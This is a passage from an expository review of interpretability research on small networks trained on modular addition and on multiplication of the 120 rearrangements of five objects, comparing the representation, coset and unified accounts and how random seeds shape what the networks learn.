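where $v_{l,j}$ is the coordinate of the number $j$ along the $l$-th principal component of the embeddings. For each of the four strongest components, the expression in brackets gives the share of the variation that the best-fitting single wave accounts for. A network counted as circular if the average was at least 99.5%. Model A and Model B both reach about 99.8%.

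| Layers | Share of networks that counted as circular |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

About two thirds of the one-layer networks and about nine tenths of the deeper ones failed the test. The pattern was noisier when the researchers plotted all the one-layer runs. The embeddings of some excluded networks lay along a line, and those of others formed three-dimensional curves like Lissajous figures, the looping shapes that appear when each coordinate oscillates at its own frequency. Such networks were more common at greater depth and also turned up at low attention rates. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work, so their paper does not establish what most of the networks in the sweeps compute.

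A network can fail the test and still have circles. If two circles are about equally strong, a principal component can blend them, and its coordinate then contains two waves. If the second wave accounts for slightly more than 0.5% of the variation in each of the four components, the network falls below the threshold. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead looked for circles with a Fourier transform, which separates the frequencies exactly, and found that principal components only loosely approximated the circles. The 34.31% is therefore probably a lower bound on the share of one-layer networks that use circles, and the true share may be much higher.

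### Repeats at fixed settings

None of the three main sweeps varied only the seed. Each run had its own random starting weights and attention rate, and in one sweep its own width. A Pizza and a Clock close together near the border may differ because of a slightly different attention rate, chance, or both. The sweeps show that the settings strongly influence the type of network, but not how often the same settings produce both types.

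Zhong and colleagues have weaker evidence that a change in the starting weights alone can lead to a different algorithm. Their closest test is the attention-free networks, where all runs of a given design had the same width, learning rate and weight decay and differed only by chance. Distance irrelevance scores varied among runs of the same design, but the typical score depended on the design. The other evidence comes from the network of width 1,024. If it took several tries at one group of settings to obtain a circular Pizza, the earlier tries must have produced something else, but the researchers do not say what, or how many tries they made.

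Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later ran the experiment missing from the sweeps. They trained 703 networks of each design at fixed settings and found that those with ordinary attention varied widely on both of the older measures.

### The frequencies four seeds learned

The evidence is better on how the seed affects the choice of frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained four one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with ordinary attention and the same design as the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. The four networks differed only in their seeds. The table lists each network's frequencies in the order it learned them.

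| Seed | Frequencies | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The cosine formula $\cos w(a+b-c)$, summed over each network's own frequencies, explains between 95% and 98% of the variance in that network's logits. All four networks therefore produce the same kind of output using different sets of frequencies. Only frequency 56 appears in two sets. If each seed had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect 1.3 such repeats, so the sets overlap about as much as chance predicts.

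The number of frequencies varied much less than which frequencies the networks learned. These four networks used three or four each. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five, and the networks from their four other seeds used three or four. Chughtai and colleagues trained simpler networks without attention on the same task, and those from their four seeds learned 13, 11, 15 and 10 frequencies. The transformers learned fewer frequencies than these simpler networks even though they have more weights.

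Some of the extra frequencies are the doubles that accompany the main circles in a Pizza. The attention-free network with seed 2 first learned 7, 22, 25, 24, 36 and 30, and then 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50, which are the doubles of the first five (36 doubles to 72, which gives the same circle as 41). None of the four transformers learned both a frequency and its double.

Chughtai and colleagues saw the variation between seeds as evidence against strong universality. They found similar variation in a larger sample of 50 networks, each trained from a different seed on rearrangements of five objects.

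### How the starting weights favour some frequencies

Before training, a network's embedding already contains every frequency in roughly equal amounts. Ding and colleagues measured the amount of frequency $k$ by its signal,

$$\|F_k\|^2, \quad\text{where}\quad F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{p-1} e^{-i2\pi kn/p}\,E_n.$$

The networks used the modulus 59, embeddings of 128 numbers and two hidden layers of 100 units, with no attention. Usually three to five of the 29 possible circles remained after training, while the signals of the rest shrank almost to zero.

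The initial embeddings consist of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, so each frequency's signal is proportional to a sum of 256 independent squares and typically starts only about 9% above or below the average. These small chance differences still affect which frequencies survive training. For each of ten starting embeddings, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks, changing the rest of the starting weights and the training split each time. The share of runs in which a frequency survived had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal.

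They then raised or lowered the initial signal of one frequency in a random embedding, left the others unchanged, and trained the network. A frequency that began far above the others survived nearly every time, and one that began far below them rarely did. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers chose which frequency to change. In another test, they gave two frequencies a substantial signal and reduced all the others almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes revived frequencies that had started near zero.

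A frequency was also more likely to survive if it had a large initial gradient, meaning that its signal grew quickly or shrank slowly in the first few steps. A simple classifier that used both the signal and the gradient separated the surviving frequencies from the others with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency dies would be right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the researchers balanced the two groups.

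Networks with the same starting embedding kept different circles when the rest of the starting weights and the split changed, so the embedding alone does not determine which circles a network keeps. The circles also affect one another. Ding and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of the signals with a system of linear equations in which each circle's growth depends on the sizes of the others. Some pairs of circles helped each other grow, and some competed.

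#### A lottery inside each hidden unit

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* traces the same kind of selection to individual hidden units. It studies a network with one hidden layer in which each unit has a separate input weight for every number. A Fourier transform splits a unit's random initial input and output weights into waves, one per frequency, so each frequency begins with its own magnitude and phase in each set of weights.

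Training favours waves whose output phase is twice their input phase, a relation Yip and colleagues had found in trained networks. For input phase $\phi$ and output phase $\psi$, the difference $D = 2\phi - \psi$ measures how far a wave is from this alignment. The wave's growth rate depends on $\cos D$, and the rate at which its phases turn towards alignment depends on $\sin D$. A wave that starts large and nearly aligned grows strongly at once, while a misaligned wave must turn first.

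A wave grows faster as it gets larger, so a frequency with a small early lead comes to dominate the unit. The researchers call this a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting magnitude and alignment, and the best ticket wins. They prove this for units that square their input and have small starting weights, which keep the units from influencing each other early in training, and they extend part of the analysis to ReLU. When the network trains on only part of the table, the frequencies compete in a similar but less tidy way while it memorises the examples, and weight decay later removes the losing waves.

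If the frequencies compete separately within each unit, a network with enough units will almost certainly learn all of them. In the experiments, a network with 512 hidden units trained on addition modulo 23 used all 11 available frequencies. If each unit picks one of the 11 independently and with equal probability, the chance that some frequency goes unpicked is less than one in $10^{19}$. Two networks of that size trained from different seeds would then learn the same set of frequencies, and the seed would affect only which units carry which frequency and with what phases.

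The transformers trained on modulus 113 also had 512 hidden units, enough for about nine per frequency, yet they kept only three to five frequencies. Ding and colleagues found that more circles survived when the embedding was longer, and fewer when weight decay was stronger. With no weight decay, every frequency survived, but the network failed to generalise. Their networks use one embedding table for all the hidden units, so the circles have to share its limited space, whereas the units in the one-layer network above read the inputs separately. This probably explains much of the difference between the two findings, although the experiments also differ in modulus, architecture and training data.

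How much the seed affects whether a run generalises also depends on the settings. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, all ten seeds generalised for modulus 10 with a weight decay of 0.1, although numerical details could make other runs in the study fail.

### How many of the choices are different

The 56 frequencies for the modulus 113 can form

$$\binom{56}{3} = \frac{56\times 55\times 54}{6} = 27{,}720$$

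sets of three. If each set counted as a separate solution, the table of sums would leave a network with three circles 27,720 possibilities. Most of these are copies of one another under different names.

The network's computation doesn't depend on the names of the input symbols. Suppose we rename every number modulo 113 by halving it. Then 10 becomes 5, and 7 becomes 60, because twice 60 is 120, which is 7 modulo 113. The sum 10 + 7 = 17 becomes 5 + 60 = 65, and 65 is the new name for 17, because twice 65 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. The whole addition table stays correct, because $u(a+b) = ua + ub$ for any fixed multiplier $u$.

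The network's weights have not changed, but its frequencies have new labels. A circle that wrapped 16 times under the old names wraps 32 times under the new ones, because each new name stands for a number twice as large. The frequencies 16, 30 and 56 become 32, 60 and 112, and the last two are the mirror images of 53 and 1. The sets {16, 30, 56} and {1, 32, 53} are therefore the same solution under two namings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use this relabelling to compare hidden units of different frequencies directly, multiplying the inputs by the inverse of each unit's frequency.

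Multiplying by $u$ and by $-u$ has the same effect on the frequencies, so the 112 possible multipliers give 56 distinct relabellings. These can turn any single frequency into any other, so the choice of one circle is only a choice of labels. No relabelling other than the trivial one sends a set of three frequencies to itself. Such a relabelling moves every frequency, in cycles of equal length, and that length divides 56. If it sent a set of three to itself, the set would consist of whole cycles, so their length would also divide 3. But no number greater than 1 divides both 56 and 3. Every class therefore contains exactly 56 sets, and the 27,720 sets of three form 27,720 / 56 = 495 classes.

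The same reasoning gives the counts for the larger sets that the networks learned with some seeds. A few sets of four do map onto themselves, so the number of classes is slightly more than a 56th of the number of sets of four.

| Number of circles | Possible sets of frequencies | Classes after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,720 | 495 |
| 4 | 367,290 | 6,566 |
| 5 | 3,819,816 | 68,211 |

More than 98% of the 27,720 triples are relabelled copies of others, and in that sense most of the apparent variety is a change of names. But the choice among the remaining 495 classes is real. Picking one triple takes about 14.8 yes-or-no questions, of which 5.8 concern the names and 9.0 concern the class.

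The four seeds of Chughtai and colleagues produced frequencies in four different classes, so no relabelling turns one seed's frequencies into another's, such as {16, 30, 56} into {11, 12, 18}. The classes also differ in how well they separate the right answer from the wrong ones. If the three circles count equally and follow the Clock formula, the correct answer always scores 3. The best wrong answer scores 2.36 with the frequencies of seed 1 and 2.57 with those of seed 4, so the gap is about a third narrower for seed 4. Every set in a class has the same gap, because a relabelling only changes which wrong answer comes second.

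A wider gap did not mean a lower loss here, since seed 4 has the lowest test loss of the four networks. A trained network can make up for a narrow gap by scaling its logits or giving its circles unequal weight. Four seeds are too few to show whether training favours some classes over others.

This argument relies on 113 being prime. With a composite modulus, relabelling cannot turn some frequencies into others. On a circle with 12 positions, for example, frequency 2 reaches only six of them and puts 1 and 7 at the same position, while frequency 1 keeps all 12 numbers separate.

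### What the training split adds

If the network trains on the whole table, relabelling the symbols is an exact symmetry. It leaves the training data unchanged, and it leaves the probability of every starting point unchanged because each symbol's initial embedding is drawn independently from the same distribution. All 56 sets in a class are therefore equally likely. Nothing in the task favours frequency 16 over frequency 17, so only the random starting weights determine which set in the class the network learns.

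A random training split breaks this symmetry in any single run. Apart from (0, 0), the table's 12,768 cells fall into 114 groups of 112, and relabelling moves each cell around within its group. A split would stay the same under every relabelling only if it included or excluded each group as a whole, and a random 30% or 40% of the cells will practically never do so. Relabelling therefore changes the set of training examples, and one set of frequencies may suit the original examples better than its relabelled copies do. Across many random splits these advantages even out, and every set in a class is equally likely again.

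In many experiments the seed fixes both the starting weights and the split, so a difference between two seeds could come from either. Ding and colleagues held the embedding fixed but varied the split together with the remaining weights, so their repeats don't separate the two. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the split stayed fixed, so it cannot explain the low correlation of 0.446 between the logits of different seeds. Under the Clock formula, logits from different frequencies are uncorrelated. If those networks follow the formula with equally strong circles, a correlation of 0.446 means that two seeds shared a little under half of their frequencies.

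## Group operations: different networks and different descriptions

With a prime modulus, any one frequency is a relabelled copy of any other. In permutation groups, a network can use several kinds of component that differ in size and in how many elements they can distinguish, so networks trained from different seeds can learn components that no relabelling would match. Two teams also studied networks of the same design on these groups and described different algorithms, which makes these groups a good case for separating disagreements about networks from disagreements about how to describe them.

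### The 120 rearrangements of five objects

The main example is $S_5$, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The product $ab$ means doing $b$ first and then $a$. The order matters because, starting from ABCDE, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The full multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells.

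A subgroup is a set of elements within a group that is itself a group, so multiplying any two members gives another member. The 24 rearrangements that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup. So do the 60 even rearrangements, which are those that take an even number of two-object swaps.

Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element produces a coset. The subgroup of 24 gives five cosets of 24 elements each, which sort the 120 rearrangements by where they send the object in place 5. Multiplying from the other side sorts them instead by which object ends up in place 5.

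A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. The obvious choice for $S_5$ assigns each element a 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles a list of five numbers. This representation is reducible because lists of five equal numbers never change and can be split off from the rest. The remaining 4 × 4 matrices do not split further and form an irreducible representation called the standard representation.

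$S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The first assigns 1 to every permutation, so it is useless for this task. The second is the sign, which is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Multiplying the matrices of the size-4 standard representation by the sign gives the other size-4 representation, called the sign-standard.

In a representation, the character of a group element is the sum of the diagonal of its matrix. For the 5 × 5 shuffling matrices, this sum equals the number of objects that stay where they are, and the standard character is one less. The standard character is therefore 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap and −1 for a rearrangement that moves all five objects. No element has a larger character than the identity in any representation.

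### The representation algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network uses an algorithm built on this last fact. The algorithm has three steps, in which $\rho(a)$ is the matrix that a representation assigns to $a$.

1. The embeddings supply the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute the character of $abc^{-1}$, where $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$:

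$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right) = \chi(abc^{-1}).$$

If $c$ is the correct answer, $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, so the character takes its largest value. With the standard representation, the correct answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 2.

The sign representation cannot identify an answer by itself, since 60 candidates share the top score. But when a network adds it to the standard representation with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2. That gap of 3 is larger than the gap of 2 from the standard representation alone.

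Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. Each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation, with

$$\rho(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos wa & -\sin wa \\ \sin wa & \cos wa \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ produces the addition formulas that the Clock uses, and the character of $a+b-c$ is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, twice the Clock's logit. The frequencies that differ between seeds in modular addition therefore correspond to irreducible representations. In the larger groups, these representations are not all alike.

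### Testing the account on one network

Chughtai and colleagues analyzed one network in detail. It had no attention, separate embeddings for the left and right inputs, and 128 hidden units. They trained it on 40% of the $S_5$ multiplication table.

The network's logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character and zero with the others. Characters of different irreducible representations are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations add up, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The test loss calculated from these two characters alone was 70% lower than the network's.

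The internal evidence supported this. Each embedding matrix had 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, with 16 for the entries of the standard representation's matrices and one for the sign. Of the hidden units, 119 carried the standard representation, 7 carried the sign and 2 were never active. Removing the standard matrix of $ab$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing among 120 answers (4.79). Removing the parts that depended on $a$ or $b$ alone did not change the loss.

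For the sign, the researchers could follow the multiplication exactly. If $s$ and $t$ are the signs of the two inputs, four hidden units give

$$\text{ReLU}(s+t) + \text{ReLU}(-s-t) - \text{ReLU}(s-t) - \text{ReLU}(t-s) = 2st.$$

They did not work out how the ReLUs multiply the 4 × 4 matrices, and later researchers took up this gap.

The figure of 84.8% is also the highest among the $S_5$ networks. The other three attention-free networks in the main comparison reached 39%, 60% and 59%, and one network trained on rearrangements of six objects reached only 34.5%. For addition modulo 113, the range was 93–98%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ReLUs, which multiply matrices only approximately and leave by-products in the logits. When they kept only the part of the hidden layer that their account predicts, the loss of the network at 39% fell to about a two-hundredth of its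 original value, which supports this explanation. The by-products therefore do not help the network find the answer, but the account does not predict them.

### What fifty seeds learned

The researchers next trained 50 attention-free networks on $S_5$ from different seeds. The networks learned the sign and standard representations most often. They learned the sign-standard and the two five-dimensional representations less often, at similar rates, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks used two representations, but some used more.

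They also trained 56 networks on seven groups, using two designs per group and four seeds per design. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the rearrangements of five objects ($S_5$) and of six objects, and the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. The table lists the results for $S_5$.

| Design | Seed | Representations, in the order learned |
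|---|---|---|
| No attention | 1 | sign, sign-standard, standard, five-dimensional (a) |
| No attention | 2 | sign, standard |
| No attention | 3 | sign, standard, five-dimensional (b) |
| No attention | 4 | sign, standard |
| Transformer | 1 | sign, sign-standard |
| Transformer | 2 | sign, sign-standard |
| Transformer | 3 | sign, standard |
| Transformer | 4 | sign, standard |

Networks trained from different random seeds varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Of the four networks without attention trained on the symmetries of the 59-sided polygon, two learned the sign representation first, one learned it third and one never learned it.

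Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simpler representations, which they took to mean those with smaller matrices. The sign representation did come first in nearly all the $S_5$ networks, but the expectation failed elsewhere. Some networks learned a five-dimensional representation although a four-dimensional one is enough to identify every answer. Networks also favoured the standard representation over the sign-standard, even though the two are the same size and the sign-standard performs better for a given total size of the weights.

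"A Toy Model of Universality" concludes that its results support weak universality and count against strong universality. Every network examined used the representation algorithm, but studying one network did not show which representations another would learn. The paper suggests that researchers might still compile a "periodic table" of the features available for a task.

On $S_5$, every renaming of the 120 elements that preserves the group operation leaves all seven characters unchanged, so no renaming turns the first transformer in the table into the third. Any of the five representations larger than 1 × 1 can identify every answer, so a workable set contains at least one of these five, with or without the sign representation. That gives 62 sets, far fewer than the 27,720 sets of three frequencies for addition modulo 113.

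The group of permutations of six objects is an exception, because an unusual renaming of its elements exchanges the standard representation with another five-dimensional one. Some of the differences between seeds on that group may therefore be differences in labels.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on the six-object group, using the same attention-free design, and described a different algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They started with the input to each hidden unit's ReLU, which is the sum of a part that depends on $a$ and a part that depends on $b$. In almost every unit, each part took only a few values and had the same value for all elements in a coset of some subgroup.

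A unit of this kind can test whether $ab$ moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The rearrangement $b$ moves that object to some place $m$, and $a$ then moves whatever is in some place $n$ to place 1, so the object reaches place 1 exactly when $m = n$. The unit assigns $a$ a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on $n$, and $b$ a value of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on $m$. The two values add up to zero exactly when $m = n$. The 24 elements $a$ with the same $n$ form a coset, as do the 24 elements $b$ with the same $m$.

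Adding a second unit with all its signs reversed gives the absolute value of this sum, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the result is above zero, $ab$ does not move the object from place 5 to place 1, and the output weights favour the 96 answers that do not make this move over the 24 that do. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places. No test counts against the correct answer, but every wrong answer sends at least two objects to the wrong places, so at least two tests count against it.

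This method can produce the same logits as the representation algorithm. Suppose each test subtracts one point from the answers it counts against. A candidate $c$ then loses one point for every object that $c$ and $ab$ send to different places. Its score is the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, minus 5, which equals the standard character of $abc^{-1}$ minus 4. The match between logits and characters was the most striking evidence for the representation algorithm, but it does not distinguish the two accounts. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link and argue that the network counts shared cosets without multiplying any matrices.

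To test the coset account, they searched for the subgroup that best fit each unit, which was feasible because $S_5$ has only 156 subgroups. More than 99.2% of the units in the 228 networks met their criterion for following the cosets of some subgroup. When they deleted the $S_5$ units that failed it, 126 of the 128 networks kept their accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

They also altered the networks in ways that should either break a coset circuit or leave it intact. Reversing the sign of either the part that depends on $a$ or the part that depends on $b$ cut accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the average loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to about $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

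Stander and colleagues considered these results incompatible with the representation account. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings stored representation matrices or that the hidden layer multiplied them. They also pointed out that $S_5$ has 156 subgroups and only seven irreducible representations, so a subgroup circuit cannot simply be a representation circuit under a different name. Every network had some units for the sign and some for the subgroup of order 24, but many also had units for other subgroups, and the mix varied with the seed.

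### One structure behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The standard representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In three dimensions, the matrices for rearrangements of four objects similarly permute the four corners of a tetrahedron.

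Each hidden unit uses two of the five vectors, $u$ and $v$, and all the units for a representation share one direction $q$. The part of the unit's input that depends on $a$ is

$$u^\top \rho(a)\, q.$$

This is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(a)$, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found, and takes at most five values, because it depends only on which of the five vectors $\rho(a)$ matches with $u$. In the example above, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of the five vectors along $q$. Wu and colleagues proved that a function of the group elements has both properties exactly when it has this form.

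Their formula for the logit of a candidate $c$ is

$$-\sum_{u,v} u^\top \rho(c)\, v \;\, \text{ReLU}\left[u^\top \rho(a)\, q - q^\top \rho(b)\, v\right],$$

where the sum runs over all 25 pairs of vectors. The matrices only permute the five vectors, so the order of the sum can change without changing its value, which gives

$$-\sum_{u,v} u^\top \rho(a^{-1} c\, b^{-1})\, v \;\, \text{ReLU}\left[q^\top (u - v)\right].$$

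The inputs and the candidate now appear only through $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $c = ab$. At the identity, $u^\top v$ is largest when $u$ and $v$ are the same vector, and the ReLU is zero for those pairs, so the minus sign does not lower the correct answer's score. A wrong candidate aligns some pairs of different vectors, and those pairs can lower its score. Wu and colleagues proved that the correct answer gets the highest score for every choice of $q$.

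The formula also explains the absolute-value result. The five vectors sum to zero, so the linear parts of the ReLUs cancel, as in modular addition.

Both earlier accounts are correct about individual units but incomplete about how the units combine. The representation account does not explain how the hidden layer performs the multiplication. The coset account does not determine the output weights or the values that a unit assigns to its cosets, and many choices consistent with it would not give a working network. It also does not explain why each unit uses a single representation, since a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

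### Proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues also showed that a network can pass the tests of the coset account without using cosets. They repeated the alterations on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so its networks cannot use coset circuits. As before, reversing one sign cut accuracy to zero, reversing both left it above 99%, and the absolute value lowered the loss.

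Their own test turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network treats every pair of inputs alike, so running it on one pair gives the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one for all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every pair where this limit is smaller than the gap. The test took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair directly.

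Wu and colleagues applied their program, which computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy, to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for most of the others. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. They warn against reading too much into this result, because turning a loosely stated explanation into a program involves cautious choices, which can make the guarantee useless even if the explanation is partly right.

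They inspected the weights and found that their explanation held for 55 of the 100 networks. In the other 45, either the direction $q$ differed between units or some of the 25 pairs were missing. Networks with a varying $q$ tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. For networks with missing pairs, the researchers speculate that the units approximate an integral, as Yip and colleagues found in modular addition. The explanation failed for 48% of networks trained on rearrangements of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even rearrangements of five.

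These 100 runs are a cleaner test of the random seed's effect than most experiments on modular addition, because all of them used the same training examples. The split between the 55 networks that fit the explanation and the 45 that do not therefore comes only from chance differences, such as the random starting weights. In all 100, the individual units had the structure that the two earlier teams had described, but the units worked together in different ways. Whether the 45 run another algorithm or a flawed version of the same one depends on how strictly we define "the same algorithm".

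The sizes of these sets of vectors may also explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. The standard representation permutes a set of five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 hidden units. The smallest set for the sign-standard representation has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 units. The six-dimensional representation needs 400, more than the 128 available. According to Wu and colleagues, ranking the representations by set size gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them in the 50-seed study.

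There is some evidence against this explanation. Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 units and saw no clear effect on which representations the networks learned, although a 32-unit layer can fit the complete standard circuit but not the sign-standard one. They did see some small networks drop the sign representation late in training to make room for a larger one, which fits the idea that representations compete for units.

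### Two different disagreements

The first two teams trained networks of the same design on the same task but disagreed about which computation the networks performed. The later proof showed that their observations about individual units were compatible, so the disagreement was about how to describe the networks. Training more networks would not have settled it, because the 228 networks that Stander and colleagues trained already had both of the observed properties.

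The differences between seeds are differences in the networks themselves. A network that uses the sign and standard representations has different weights and logits from one that also uses a five-dimensional representation, whether we call its components matrices, cosets or sets of vectors. The combined account does not remove this variation, but it partly explains why some outcomes are more common than others.

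### Computing the destination before training

If the possible components are known in advance, it might be possible to predict which solution a network will reach. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) made such a prediction in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. Each coordinate of an embedding assigns a number to each of the 120 elements of $S_5$, so it is a point in a 120-dimensional space. The irreducible representations divide this space into separate parts, and a representation with $d \times d$ matrices takes up $d^2$ dimensions. The parts have 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 dimensions.

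The matrix that extracts the part for one representation is

$$P = \frac{d}{|G|}\sum_{g} \chi(g)\,R(g),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of elements and $R(g)$ is the matrix that moves the entry for each element $x$ to the entry for $gx$. (For representations with complex characters, the formula uses the complex conjugate of $\chi(g)$.) Everything in it comes from the multiplication table, so a researcher can calculate $P$ before training begins.

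Multiplying $a$ on the left by one element and $b$ on the right by another changes the answer predictably and leaves the task essentially the same. Jeong and colleagues proved that the only subspaces that respect this symmetry on both sides are combinations of the parts above. To solve the task, a combination must also distinguish all the elements, which rules out the sign by itself. The smallest combinations that can do this are the standard and the sign-standard representations, with 16 dimensions each. They call the destination essentially unique, up to this tie.

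Twenty networks trained without intervention took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, with a range from 27,600 to 160,500. Confining the embeddings to the 16-dimensional subspace throughout training reduced the median to 150 steps, while confining them once, at the start, gave 240 to 270. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size never fitted even the training examples. Networks left with only the parts that cannot distinguish all the elements never generalised either, and all ten seeds got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right.

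These results show that the subspace is sufficient and that it saves a great deal of time, but not that an unaided network ends up there. The 20 untouched runs are better evidence on that question. Jeong and colleagues measured alignment, the share of an embedding's squared size that lies in the subspace. Alignment is 0.133 for a random start, and the median at the end of training was 0.905. But eight of the 20 runs finished between 0.33 and 0.58, with roughly half of their embeddings outside the subspace, and still generalised fully.

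With all 20 seeds, the tie broke in favour of the standard representation, which the earlier teams had found in coset circuits. This default was strong, but the researchers could override it. When they gave the starting embedding an alignment of 0.15 with the other candidate, three of ten runs switched to that representation, and at 0.18 all ten did.

This result is compatible with the 50-seed study, though it shows more regularity than that study might suggest. In both, attention-free networks on $S_5$ usually learned the standard representation. The 50-seed study counted every representation that contributed to the logits, and some networks had several. The eight poorly aligned runs may also have learned other representations alongside the standard one, but the alignment figure does not show what the rest of the embedding contained. Two transformers learned the sign-standard representation,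 which suggests that the default depends on the design or on chance.

The claim that networks converge to a nearly unique solution assumes that training finds the smallest subspace that works. The proof does not show this, and the symmetry argument alone allows all 62 workable sets of representations. The prediction also covers only the embeddings. Two networks can use the same 16 dimensions and still combine their hidden units differently, as many of the 45 unexplained networks probably did.

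Modular addition has many more tied options. For modulus 113, each of the 56 frequencies has a two-dimensional representation that would be enough by itself to do the task, but the trained networks kept at least three frequencies.

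## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

Wu and colleagues' explanation fitted some of their 100 networks for $S_5$ but not others. Before we can count the algorithms in those networks, we have to decide what makes two algorithms the same. There are at least four reasonable standards, listed here from loosest to strictest.

1. Same answers: the two networks give the same output for every input.
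2. Same template: both follow one general recipe, which leaves some details open.
3. Same steps: both compute the same intermediate quantities, and each quantity depends on the same earlier ones. The values may have different names in the two networks.
4. Same circuit: the units and connections match once we have renamed the units and the inputs.

Two networks that meet a strict standard will normally meet the looser ones too.

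In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a related scheme that separates what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The same-answers standard compares what networks compute, and the same-circuit standard compares their parts. Templates and steps both belong to the middle level, which Marr called algorithmic. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to neural networks. The paper points out that in one sense we already know how a trained network works, since we can read every weight, but a description at that level doesn't help anyone understand it.

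### Testing the steps

The theory of causal abstraction lets researchers test the same-steps standard. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An algorithm is a causal model with a few variables, and a network is one with a variable for every unit. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if some map from the network's states to the algorithm's states respects interventions, meaning that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. In the "constructive" version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and some units may belong to no group.

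Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two before it adds the third. We run it on 4, 5 and 9 and record the activity of the units that we think hold the first sum, 4 + 5 = 9. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity of those units with the recorded activity. If we are right, the network now answers 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If those units actually hold the sum of the last two numbers, the recorded activity represents 5 + 9 = 14, and the network answers 1 + 14 = 15.

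This test is an interchange intervention. The usual score is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b\in X}\sum_{s\in X}\mathbb{1}\left[A(b,s)=N(b,s)\right].$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, and IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy. $A(b,s)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when one of its variables is set to the value it would have on $s$, and $N(b,s)$ is the network's output after the matching change. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

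### Four hard cases

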